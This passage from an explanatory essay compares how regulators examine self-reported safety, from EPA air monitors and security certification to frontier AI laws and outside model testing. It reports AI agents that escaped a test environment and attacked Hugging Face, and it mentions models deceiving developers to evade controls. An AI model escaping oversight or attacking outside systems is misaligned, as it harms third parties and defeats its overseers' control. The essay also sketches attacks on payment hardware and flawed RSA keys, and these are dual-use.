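The EPA's inspector general also compared pollution when monitors were on and when they were off, using estimates based on satellites, weather data and ground monitors. According to EPA OIG's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), fine-particle pollution from 2014 to 2020 was about 4% higher near daily monitors when they were off, and about 9% higher near monitors that run every third day when those were off. These averages are weak evidence because they aren't adjusted for weather or season. The estimates also partly use ground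 monitor readings, so a missing reading might itself change the estimate.

The results for individual sites are more useful. Of 423 sites with part-time monitors, 151 had significantly worse air when the monitor was off, and only 17 had worse air when it was on. Most of these monitors follow a published calendar, so the difference may come from polluters who time their emissions, as in Zou's study. Daily monitors are a better test of whether agencies switch monitors off at convenient moments, and their results were nearly even, with 22 sites having worse air when the monitor was off and 24 when it was on. An earlier EPA analysis likewise found no general tendency to miss bad days, although 79 of 1,343 fine-particle monitors did show one. If agencies are skipping bad days on purpose, only a small minority seem to do it.

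The sites with worse air on days off are a minority, but at 31 of them, counting the missed pollution would turn a pass into a fail. Auditors are also unlikely to notice. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency, the EPA examined about 20 data points. The EPA's Office of Inspector General estimates that the agency would submit about 446,000 data points over three years for fine particles alone, including nearly 3,000 codes that explain a missing value.

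The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share them with the inspector general. It did stop publishing the monitoring calendar and promised a tool by January 30, 2026, to screen for suspicious gaps. That month, an official from the inspector general's office told Federal News Network that he could not say whether the EPA was using such tools (*Does your air quality data tell the whole story?*, 2026).

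### Lying, choosing a favorable method and not looking

An organization that supplies its own figures can make itself look safer by lying, by choosing a method that gives a favorable result, or by not looking for risks. An examiner needs different evidence to detect each.

Lying means reporting something one knows to be false. A nursing home lies if its staff know that a resident broke her hip in a fall and deliberately leave the fall off the form, but not if they forget to include it. An examiner can catch false reports by checking them against a second record of the same event, such as a hospital bill, but she may not be able to tell whether the error was deliberate.

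The German banks seem mostly to have chosen favorable methods. No single estimate could be proved false, since a company with a 0.4% chance of default may still default. The bias can be detected only by comparing thousands of estimates with what happened, which takes years. Keeping an old method can also be a way of choosing a favorable one. Carrier Management (2020) reports that a US Government Accountability Office review that year found some states had resisted newer air monitors for fear of higher readings.

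Choosing a favorable method can differ only slightly from lying. The nursing home star ratings count some uses of antipsychotic drugs as appropriate if the resident has a qualifying diagnosis, so a home can improve its score by giving fewer drugs or by recording more diagnoses. A doctor who resolves a doubtful case in the home's favor has chosen a favorable method, but one who invents an illness has lied. *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use* reports that homes have recorded too many of these diagnoses and left out some of the drugs.

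An organization can report only accurate figures and still omit a risk by not measuring it. If a monitor stops on bad days, every reading it does record may be accurate. Equipment also breaks down for ordinary reasons, so an examiner has to study when the gaps occur. She has even less evidence if nobody ever installed a monitor, as in about two-thirds of American counties, or if an AI company never tests for a particular danger.

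Not measuring a risk can also do more harm than lying about it, because the organization itself then doesn't know how large the risk is. A state that switches off its air monitor doesn't know how bad the air was, whereas the German banks apparently knew which borrowers were risky and charged them more, even while they told their supervisors something else.

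## Computer security certification since 1970

Regulators could avoid some of these problems by running their own tests instead of relying on a firm's figures. Computer security examiners have done this for decades. But examiners can still certify a dangerous product if they test the wrong part of it or test it under conditions its users never meet. They may also want to please whoever pays them.

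### Ware's plan for certifying military computers

American defense agencies used to keep their computers in locked vaults. In the late 1960s they began buying machines that served many people at once, some of them at distant terminals, so a lock on the door no longer stopped one user from reading another's files. In 1967 the Defense Department set up a task force on the problem, led by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

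*Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970) recommended that specialists certify a system's design before anyone trusted it with secrets. They would list every piece of hardware and software that security depended on, work out how each could fail and how likely that was, and use the results to estimate the chance that the whole system would leak. A team would then certify each installation on site, including the staff's procedures, the physical protection and the communication lines. Examiners would recertify the system at intervals and whenever it malfunctioned or somebody changed it.

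Ware wanted the examiners to be independent of the people who designed or ran the system. The examiners also had to try to break in, because users of shared computers kept finding sequences of actions that the designers had not foreseen. If the information was sensitive enough, some of these attempts would be unannounced.

It would have been hard to prepare for such an examination without making the system safer. But the examinations would have been expensive, since every site needed its own, and Ware admitted that an adequate procedure was difficult to define in detail. The plan also suited an agency that, unlike a company selling computers, was responsible for both the computer and the secrets and so would itself suffer from a leak.

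### The Orange Book

*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), a participant's history, reports that by the end of the 1970s the Defense Department had decided to evaluate commercial products instead of paying contractors to build secure systems. In 1981 it set up a center for these evaluations within the National Security Agency (NSA). The center published its criteria in August 1983, in what became known as the Orange Book.

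The passing classes, from lowest to highest, were C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. A C2 system made each user log in, kept a record of what users did, and let the owner of a file decide who else could read it. From B1 upward, the system also enforced labels such as "secret", whatever the file's owner wanted. For A1, the vendor had to analyze the design mathematically.

Government teams did the evaluations, so a vendor could not shop around for a lenient examiner. But the teams examined a product on particular hardware, before any customer had installed it, which covered only the design stage of Ware's plan.

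The evaluators also created work that did little for security. The Orange Book required only modest documentation in the C2 and B1 classes, but by the mid-1980s evaluators insisted on more extensive design documents because they could not understand the products without them. Vendors added staff or hired contractors to write them. Lipner reports that the documents satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the engineers who built the products.

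The center had expected vendors to start at C2 and work their way up, but most stopped near the bottom. A 1987 policy with the slogan "C2 by '92" required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Completed evaluations rose from between two and four a year before 1992 to 17 in 1994, but only about 15 of the scheme's roughly 75 evaluations were at B2 or above. Digital Equipment, the last major vendor to attempt a high class, canceled its evaluation in 1990 because too few customers wanted the product. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) criticized the process for not rewarding security beyond the Orange Book's specific requirements.

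Vendors had a good reason to stop short of the higher classes, which mainly protected information with military classifications. Most commercial customers had no such information. Even the military had trouble with these classes. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with secure messaging, a system that strictly enforced classification labels was almost unusable.

### What a C2 rating covered

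In spring 1995 a security consultant showed a conference audience how to bypass the security of Windows NT, Microsoft's operating system for businesses. He started a PC from a floppy disk so that Windows never ran, then read, copied and deleted protected files without leaving a trace. The NSA still gave Windows NT a C2 security rating on July 31, according to Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995).

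The NSA insisted that no system could get a C2 rating unless its software and hardware together prevented this trick. The two Compaq computers in the evaluation met this requirement because their floppy drives were disabled. Linux Today's *NT scales C2 security heights* adds that the rating also required users to turn networking off. So the rating was accurate for computers with no working floppy drive and no network connection, but few customers had computers like that.

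The Defense Information Systems Agency planned to install Windows NT across a 6,500-node network. It had paid for an independent study, which concluded in June 1995 that Windows NT could not provide the security C2 required because of the floppy problem. The agency's chief information officer said she didn't know of that conclusion and that she treated the NSA as the authority on such matters. A plug-in card that could lock the floppy drive cost $100 to $300, or about $0.7 million to $2 million for 6,500 computers. The rating made it easier not to spend that money, because it seemed to settle whether Windows NT was secure enough.

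Microsoft's *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT* explained that the rating applied only to the product, and that each site had to get its own installation certified, including the hardware and surroundings. Ware's second stage had thus become the customer's job. Experts told Route Fifty that customers rarely took the necessary precautions. Microsoft also left some components out of the evaluation. It said it did so to save time and that they would have passed.

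Later evaluations were more realistic. According to Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999), Windows NT 4.0 earned its C2 rating both on a network and as a standalone system. But a panelist at a workshop several years later said of C2 ratings that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't", according to the National Research Council's *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004).

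### Common Criteria and the choice of laboratory

Only American vendors could use the NSA's scheme, and other countries set up their own, so a company that sold on both sides of the Atlantic needed two evaluations. In the late 1990s governments agreed on a joint scheme called the Common Criteria. Seventeen countries were carrying out evaluations under it by 2015, and nine more accepted the results.

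To get a certificate, a vendor first writes a "security target" that describes the product, the threats it is meant to resist, and the vendor's assumptions about the product's surroundings. The vendor can write its own requirements or adopt a "protection profile", a ready-made set for a type of product such as a payment terminal. It then pays a licensed commercial laboratory of its choice to check the product against the target. A government body reads the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. A rating from EAL1 to EAL7 indicates how thorough the check was, so a product can get a high rating even if its target sets weak security requirements.

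A vendor with a weak component can exclude it from the target of evaluation, or state an assumption that only trustworthy people will be able to reach the machine, so that the weakness does not count. When Microsoft won a Common Criteria certificate in 2002, The Register (2002) called the conditions of the test system "restrictive and artificial", though it considered other manufacturers' certificates much the same.

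The vendor can also look for a lenient laboratory. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes this as a clear conflict of interest. Governments try to prevent it by threatening to revoke the licenses of bad laboratories. Suppose that a laboratory earns an extra €300,000 a year by being lenient, and that losing its license would cost it €5 million. The threat deters it only if leniency raises its annual chance of losing the license by at least 6 percentage points. Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its license, and laboratories with high standards complained to them of losing business.

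Paying the examiner differently might remove this conflict, as researchers have tried with pollution auditors in India, but it would not have fixed the narrow scope of the Windows NT evaluation. The NSA had no reason to please Microsoft, and it still rated a configuration that hardly anyone used.

In the late 1990s, more people began to make a living finding security flaws, and their work provided an informal test of the certificates. Lipner reports that evaluated products fared no better under attack than unevaluated ones. This is weak evidence, because popular products probably attract both more evaluations and more attackers. Still, the countries in the scheme eventually decided that detailed examinations based on design documents brought no benefit, and switched to narrower tests of specified features. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme stated that broad evaluations of operating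 systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

### Payment terminals and bank hardware

Shops use PIN entry devices to read customers' cards and PINs. A criminal who has a customer's PIN and card details can make a copy of the card that works in older cash machines, so the protection profile for these devices requires them to resist taps that record PINs. Murdoch and colleagues found several devices on sale that did not resist such taps.

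Sellers advertised the Ingenico i3300, a PIN entry device, as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A criminal could cut a small hole in its case and hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried the PIN unencrypted. The device had a compartment in the back where the tap would fit. Criminals were already carrying out similar attacks before researchers published this one.

The researchers could not find out which laboratory had tested the device or get the report, although both should be public under the Common Criteria. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the device, but no government body had certified it. The British banks' trade body ran its own version of the scheme and called such devices "evaluated", and vendors then advertised them as "certified". Because the laboratory's name was secret, nobody could threaten its license.

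The IBM 4758, a device that banks used to store cryptographic keys, failed for a different reason. Its examination was real and strict, and its hardware earned the highest level of FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic equipment. An attacker trying to open it would have had to get past tamper-detecting mesh, epoxy, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. But the evaluation did not cover the software that controlled what users could do with the keys.

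That software let a user take a valuable key out of the device only if another strong key encrypted it. A strong key had 112 bits, in two 56-bit halves. For compatibility with older systems, the device could also make short 56-bit keys, which an attacker in 2001 could find in about two days by trying every possibility. The software did not tie the halves of a strong key together, so an attacker could find two short keys, join them into a 112-bit key that the device accepted as strong, and use it to take out all the other keys. This meant trying at most 2 × 2⁵⁶ keys instead of an infeasible 2¹¹², and it did not require drilling into the device.

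Ware had warned of many of these problems four decades earlier, but Murdoch and colleagues find that later schemes dropped some of his advice.

| Ware's recommendation in 1970 | Practice in payment security by 2012 |
|---|---|
| Examiners act for the agency responsible for the system | The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory |
| Examiners certify each installation | Public schemes certify only designs, and card companies keep their own checks private |
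| Examiners recertify at intervals and after changes | Certificates expire, but usually after the vendor has stopped selling the product |
| Agencies take care when adding uncertified parts to a certified system | Vendors often certify only the part that is most convenient |

They also point out that Ware wrote for a single agency that would bear the harm itself, whereas responsibility for a card payment is divided among banks, card companies, manufacturers and customers. When fraud happens, the customer often takes the blame. Banks have asked courts to treat certification as evidence that their systems are secure, while refusing to show customers the reports. A certificate can therefore benefit a bank by helping it pass on the loss, even if it does nothing to prevent fraud.

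### Comparing certificates with actual security

A buyer can't judge from individual failures whether certified products are generally safer than others. Benjamin Edelman, an economist, tested this for TRUSTe, a company whose privacy seal appeared on many websites. He looked up more than 500,000 popular sites in SiteAdvisor, a service that rated how safe sites were. He reports in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

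Even if the company issuing a seal rejects some bad sites, the sites that get it can be worse than average if bad sites are more eager to get it. Suppose 1,000 sites apply, of which 100 are untrustworthy, and the company rejects 120, including 52 of the untrustworthy ones. Of the 880 sites that get the seal, 48 are untrustworthy, or about 5.5%. If the share among all sites is lower than that, a visitor who sees the seal should trust the site less.

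TRUSTe (2006) disputed the finding, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's figures, as the example shows. A better objection is that the seal covered privacy policies, whereas SiteAdvisor rated safety more broadly. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. But in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman found that the gap remained when he compared only complex commercial sites. He also found that the seal of a stricter rival, BBBOnline, had some positive value, so seals don't necessarily attract the wrong sites.

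Edelman's study doesn't show what a site does to pass. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) investigated this in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* by testing the services that scan sites. Online shops that accept cards usually have to hire an approved company to scan their websites for weaknesses. The researchers built a shop with 35 security flaws that they could switch on and off, and had six of these services scan it. None fully followed the industry's scanning guidelines, and the researchers obtained certificates while serious flaws remained. A shop that wanted only the certificate could therefore have left those flaws unfixed.

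The researchers also scanned 1,203 real shops with their own tool and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. That figure is a weaker measure of danger, since a violation may be minor and hard to exploit. The test shop is better evidence because the researchers knew exactly which flaws it had.

Even a conscientious examiner can miss a flaw that requires unusual expertise to find. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), Nemec, Sys and colleagues described a flaw, now known as ROCA, in Infineon chips used in identity cards, passports and laptops. Many of the chips had both Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certificates. The chips generated keys for RSA, a form of encryption in which the secret is a pair of large prime numbers, p and q. Anyone may know the product p × q, but working out p and q from it should be practically impossible.

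Finding large primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's software took a shortcut. Every prime had the form

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is the product of the first several dozen primes or more, depending on the length of the key, and only k and a vary. This left far fewer possibilities than a random choice would have. The researchers could recognize a weak key almost instantly from its public half, and estimated that breaking a common 2,048-bit key would take at most about 140 years of work by one processor, which an attacker could divide among thousands of processors. Estonia had issued about 750,000 identity cards with the flaw.

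The ROCA flaw had been in Infineon's chips since at least 2012. Infineon had kept its key-generation method secret, so outside mathematicians had to infer it from the keys. ROCA is therefore not clear evidence that anyone aimed for the certificate instead of security. But it shows why the search for flaws shouldn't end with certification, since the same mistake can be in millions of certified devices.

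### SOC 2 and the Delve allegations

Companies that buy software as an online service rarely get to test the supplier's computers, so they ask for a SOC 2 report. The supplier describes its system and lists its security measures, known as controls, such as deleting a customer's data when the customer leaves. It then hires an accounting firm to check them under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

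As under the Common Criteria, the supplier therefore chooses the examiner and much of what she examines, but here no government body reviews each report. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) quotes a security adviser, Jeff Brown, as saying that a Type II report was only ever meant to confirm that particular controls worked during a limited period, not to guarantee security.

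Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for these audits and promises to cut months of work to days. In March 2026, a group of anonymous customers writing as DeepDelver (2026) accused the company in *Delve* of faking much of the process. They alleged that Delve supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and sent customers to audit firms that signed whatever they received.

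The accusation rests largely on a leaked spreadsheet with links to clients' reports, 494 of them SOC 2 reports. A search of these found one stock sentence about security software in 493 reports and a sentence with a grammatical mistake in 492. News coverage often describes 493 of the reports as nearly identical, but that figure only counts those containing the stock sentence. Shared wording does not prove fraud, since companies with similar systems may reasonably use the same template to describe them.

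The auditors' conclusions are harder to explain. The group found the same tests and conclusions, including one with a missing word, in all 259 Type II reports. It also found drafts that contained the auditor's verdict before the client had described its own business. In all 259 reports, the auditor reported being unable to test how the company announced major changes in staff roles, because there had been none. If each company independently had a 95% chance of going three months without such a change, the chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 600,000.

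Delve's chief executive told customers that the allegations were false and that their reports remained valid. According to IANS, the company says that independent auditors, not Delve, issue the final opinions, that customers can choose their auditor, and that the allegedly fake evidence consisted of standard templates. The chief executive also described the leaked files as drafts. If so, their conclusions may have been placeholders that auditors replaced after doing their own tests. The signed reports and the auditors' working papers would show whether this happened.

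The allegations were still unproven in late May, according to *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026). The accounts of the case by IANS and Chio mention no finding by a court, a regulator or the accountants' institute.

### Buyers who want only the document

Much of what DeepDelver describes would be a problem even if every auditor were honest. The group's own company adopted security policies that it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. It chose Delve partly on price, after bargaining the fee down from $15,000 to $6,000. Many of its customers accepted the report without reading it. The company had never had a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, and it began serious security work only when stricter customers asked for things such as the results of one.

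These admissions are more believable than the accusers' claims about Delve because they are about the accusers themselves. The company's effort followed scrutiny rather than risk, since its data had been in just as much danger before the stricter customers arrived.

A buyer's purchasing department may have little reason to read a supplier's SOC 2 report. Reading it carefully takes hours and may delay a purchase that colleagues want. If an approved supplier with a report later leaks data, the department can show that it followed the rules, and much of the harm falls on people whose data the supplier held. Chio, whose company sells software for checking suppliers, argues that buyers should ask whether a supplier does what its report claims, instead of whether it has one.

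Punishing fraud would not change this. An honest auditor can write an accurate report on a short list of easy controls, and a buyer who only wants to see that a report exists will accept it as readily as a thorough one. A supplier that pays more for a thorough report gets nothing extra from that buyer.

### Minimum standards and aviation

Certification has still done some good. Before the Orange Book, many commercial systems lacked security features that are now ordinary. Lipner thinks the scheme did more harm than good, but he grants that most major vendors sought a C2 rating and that the features it required, such as controls on who can open a file, are common today. He is unsure whether vendors would have added them anyway.

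The rating could at least expose a missing feature. In 1984 IBM's security product RACF received only a C1 rating, apparently because it did not prevent new files from containing data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the system too much, but a competing product had it and won a C2 rating. Customers who couldn't test either product learned something useful from the ratings. A minimum standard can work well if the feature it requires is easy to check and customers need it.

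Participants in the National Research Council's 2004 workshop named aircraft electronics as an area where people generally consider certification effective. Rushby (2006), in *Can Certification Be Made More Scientific?*, explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only whole airplanes, engines and propellers. Examiners judge software as part of the aircraft it will control, so a manufacturer cannot get a safe component certified and then connect it to a dangerous one, which is what happened with the IBM 4758.

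The examination also starts from the hazard. Engineers list what could go wrong and rank it by severity, and the worst failures must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the life of the entire fleet. Suppose that a fleet will fly for 10⁷ hours in total, and that each of ten subsystems could fail catastrophically in ten ways. Each kind of failure may then happen at most once in

10⁷ × 10 × 10 = 10⁹ hours

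of flight. This tells engineers where to spend their effort, because a failure that would merely annoy passengers has a much looser limit.

Testing cannot confirm such a low rate, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Examiners therefore also judge software by whether the manufacturer followed approved methods for writing and checking it. Rushby finds little evidence about which of these methods work, and sums up the attitude behind them as "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried." An airline's good safety record might result as much from careful engineers as from the certificate.

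Aviation certification has failed too. Flight-control software contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. The process started from the hazard, but that was not enough because Boeing misjudged how pilots would react to a fault.

Aviation also has advantages that computer security certifiers would find hard to copy. A crash is public and investigators usually find its cause, whereas a company may never notice that someone has copied its data. Most software faults in an airplane are accidents, but an attacker looks for whatever the examiner didn't check. Rushby thinks that prescribed methods work best in fields that change slowly, because the rules can include lessons from past failures, and are less suitable where the problems and the technology are new.

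## What outsiders examine at frontier AI companies

AI models change faster than the operating systems that the Orange Book's evaluators examined, and the main Western rules for examining AI models have applied for less than two years.

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose models. Most of the largest ones publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A test might measure whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether it can break into a computer network by itself. The company publishes the results with the model in a system card, which also describes the model's safeguards.

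Companies also use their own models internally, sometimes before release and sometimes without ever releasing them. This can be dangerous even without customers. A model with access to a company's computers could damage them or reach other people's, and a thief could copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier models has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

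The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new or "substantially modified" model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how involved outside evaluators were. They can include this information in a system card.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

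Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

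The penalty for breaking these rules is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest company with the full set of duties, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

An attack in July 2026 showed how much SB 53 leaves out. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office describes how hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got out of a test environment while running on experimental OpenAI models. They attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

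The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls also counts, but only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California has pursued the case under other laws. The California Attorney General's Office served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29 and says it is monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued on November 16, and the complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified,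 according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026).

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, largely copies California's definitions and duties but is stricter in several ways. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for violations after the first. A company that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months must get the state's agreement. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and write detailed rules, and the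 large developers will pay its costs.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have given the state's attorney general access to companies' unredacted safety plans, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

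The European Union's AI Act has applied to makers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. The makers of the most powerful models must evaluate and secure them, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. They can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

The European penalties could be much larger than the American ones. Under the text the EU adopted in 2024, the European Commission can, from August 2, 2026, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion. The Commission can also demand documents and test a model itself.

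### Voluntary testing before release

SB 53 requires a large developer to say how it uses outside evaluators, but does not require it to use any. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, a 2025 draft of the bill would have required yearly outside audits, starting only in 2030 so that the new AI auditing industry had time to grow.

Outside testing depends mostly on agreements between companies and evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked as of December 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, had tested some models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. METR, a private nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work.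 OpenAI and Anthropic had also tested each other's models.

Most evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. A few projects, mainly with the government institutes, also gave evaluators internal documents or the model's written reasoning. Evaluators mostly studied what models can do and, increasingly, how they tend to behave, such as whether they deceive people. They rarely examined how a company makes safety decisions.

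### The AI Safety Index

Public scorecards cover companies whether or not they cooperate. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas.

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent a survey to the nine companies, five of which answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades to get an overall score.

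| Company | Score (A = 4.0) | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | B- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F |
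| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- | F |

"Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The institute gives OpenAI an overall grade of C+ in its text but C in its table. The C seems right because the index appears to round down. OpenAI's score is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and Anthropic's 2.66 is just below the 2.7 needed for a B-.

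The gaps between the top three companies and the bottom three are meaningful, but small differences are not, because experts chose their own weights and not every expert graded every area. Some indicators also have little to do with how safely a company works. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

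Every company scored at least as high for sharing information as for assessing risk. Companies may be better at describing their safety work than at doing it. But the institute admits that it often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or just discloses little, because it relies mainly on what companies publish.

### Examination around the release date

Most public documents and outside tests come just before a model's release or on the same day. The AI company chooses that date, so it knows when most of this scrutiny will come, whereas a nursing home has to guess when its inspectors will arrive.

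Outsiders pay much less attention to companies' internal use of models. Under SB 53, a company "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to others, so it can use a model internally for any length of time without publishing a report on it. The state receives summaries of any risk assessments from that period, but these summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and the law does not require anyone to check them by testing the model.

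The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that companies and evaluators pay too little attention to the risks of internal use. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external tests related to internal use, and it said outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company.

A model may also be most dangerous during internal use. The attorney general's complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models. There can be a good reason for this, since evaluators trying to learn what a model can do need a version that does not refuse requests. But such a version can do more damage if it escapes, and the attack on Hugging Face began during testing.

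Updates between major releases are another gap. SB 53 requires a new report only for a "substantially modified" model, and each company sets out in its framework how it decides what counts. If a company improves a model slightly every month and treats none of the changes as substantial, customers could be using a very different model after a year from the one described in the system card. Brundage and colleagues found that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside evaluators access to reassess them.

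### Risks on and off the list

Brundage and colleagues sort the risks from frontier AI into four categories and check whether company policies and laws cover them.

| Risk | Companies' own policies | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Unintended behavior by AI systems | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Information security, such as theft of weights | Fully | Fully | Fully |
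| Social harms, such as emotional dependence and self-harm | Partly | No | Partly |

They tested their categories against the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents. The categories covered every case in which a frontier system had done very significant harm.

The social harms that the state laws leave out still reach the courts. According to the Future of Life Institute, families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides they say chatbots encouraged. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and SB 53 does not require a company to assess the danger beforehand, because a single suicide falls far below its threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

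Outsiders can learn very little about how well companies protect their model weights, although information security looks well covered in the table. The Future of Life Institute does not grade spending on this protection because companies rarely disclose it. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but they may redact details that would weaken their security if published. Under the law, a theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury, or if a catastrophic risk results in harm.

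The secrecy has a sensible reason, since a detailed public account of a company's defenses would help thieves. But it also means the public has to take the company's word for how good those defenses are.

### Whether a test is any good

A company can truthfully say it tested for a danger even if the test was too weak to find it. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a cyberattack on each independent attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will probably see it fail, but one who allows ten has about an 89% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The results also depend on which tools the model gets and how skillfully the tester writes the instructions.

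SB 53 requires a company to summarize its assessments, but sets no standard for how hard the company must try to bring out a model's abilities. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. It also requires a company to run the tests its framework promises, which partly addresses failing to look for risks. But the company still has considerable freedom to choose a favorable method. The German banks had similar freedom when they estimated their borrowers' chances of default.

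Outsiders often lack the information to judge a test. Brundage and colleagues report that system cards frequently leave out details of the methods and sometimes do not name the outside evaluators.

A few outsiders have checked companies' safety tests. Besides METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, Brundage and colleagues mention an outside review of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded in mid-2026 that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

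### Who chooses the examiner

Companies usually decide which private evaluators to invite and what to show them. Most of the contracts are confidential, and a company can influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether the evaluator publishes it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers note that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay some evaluators, which also limits their independence. Even without payment, an evaluator that angers a company may lose access to its next model.

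The Future of Life Institute can assess companies without an invitation, but it sees little beyond public information and has to assume that companies' official reports are true. At present, the private examiners with the most access tend to depend on the company's goodwill, while the more independent ones rely largely on what it publishes. A government can have both independence and access if it has the legal power to demand documents. California used that power when it issued its subpoena, but only after an attack. The European Commission's power to test models could in principle provide independent access before anything goes wrong.

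### Comparison with food, accounts and consumer products

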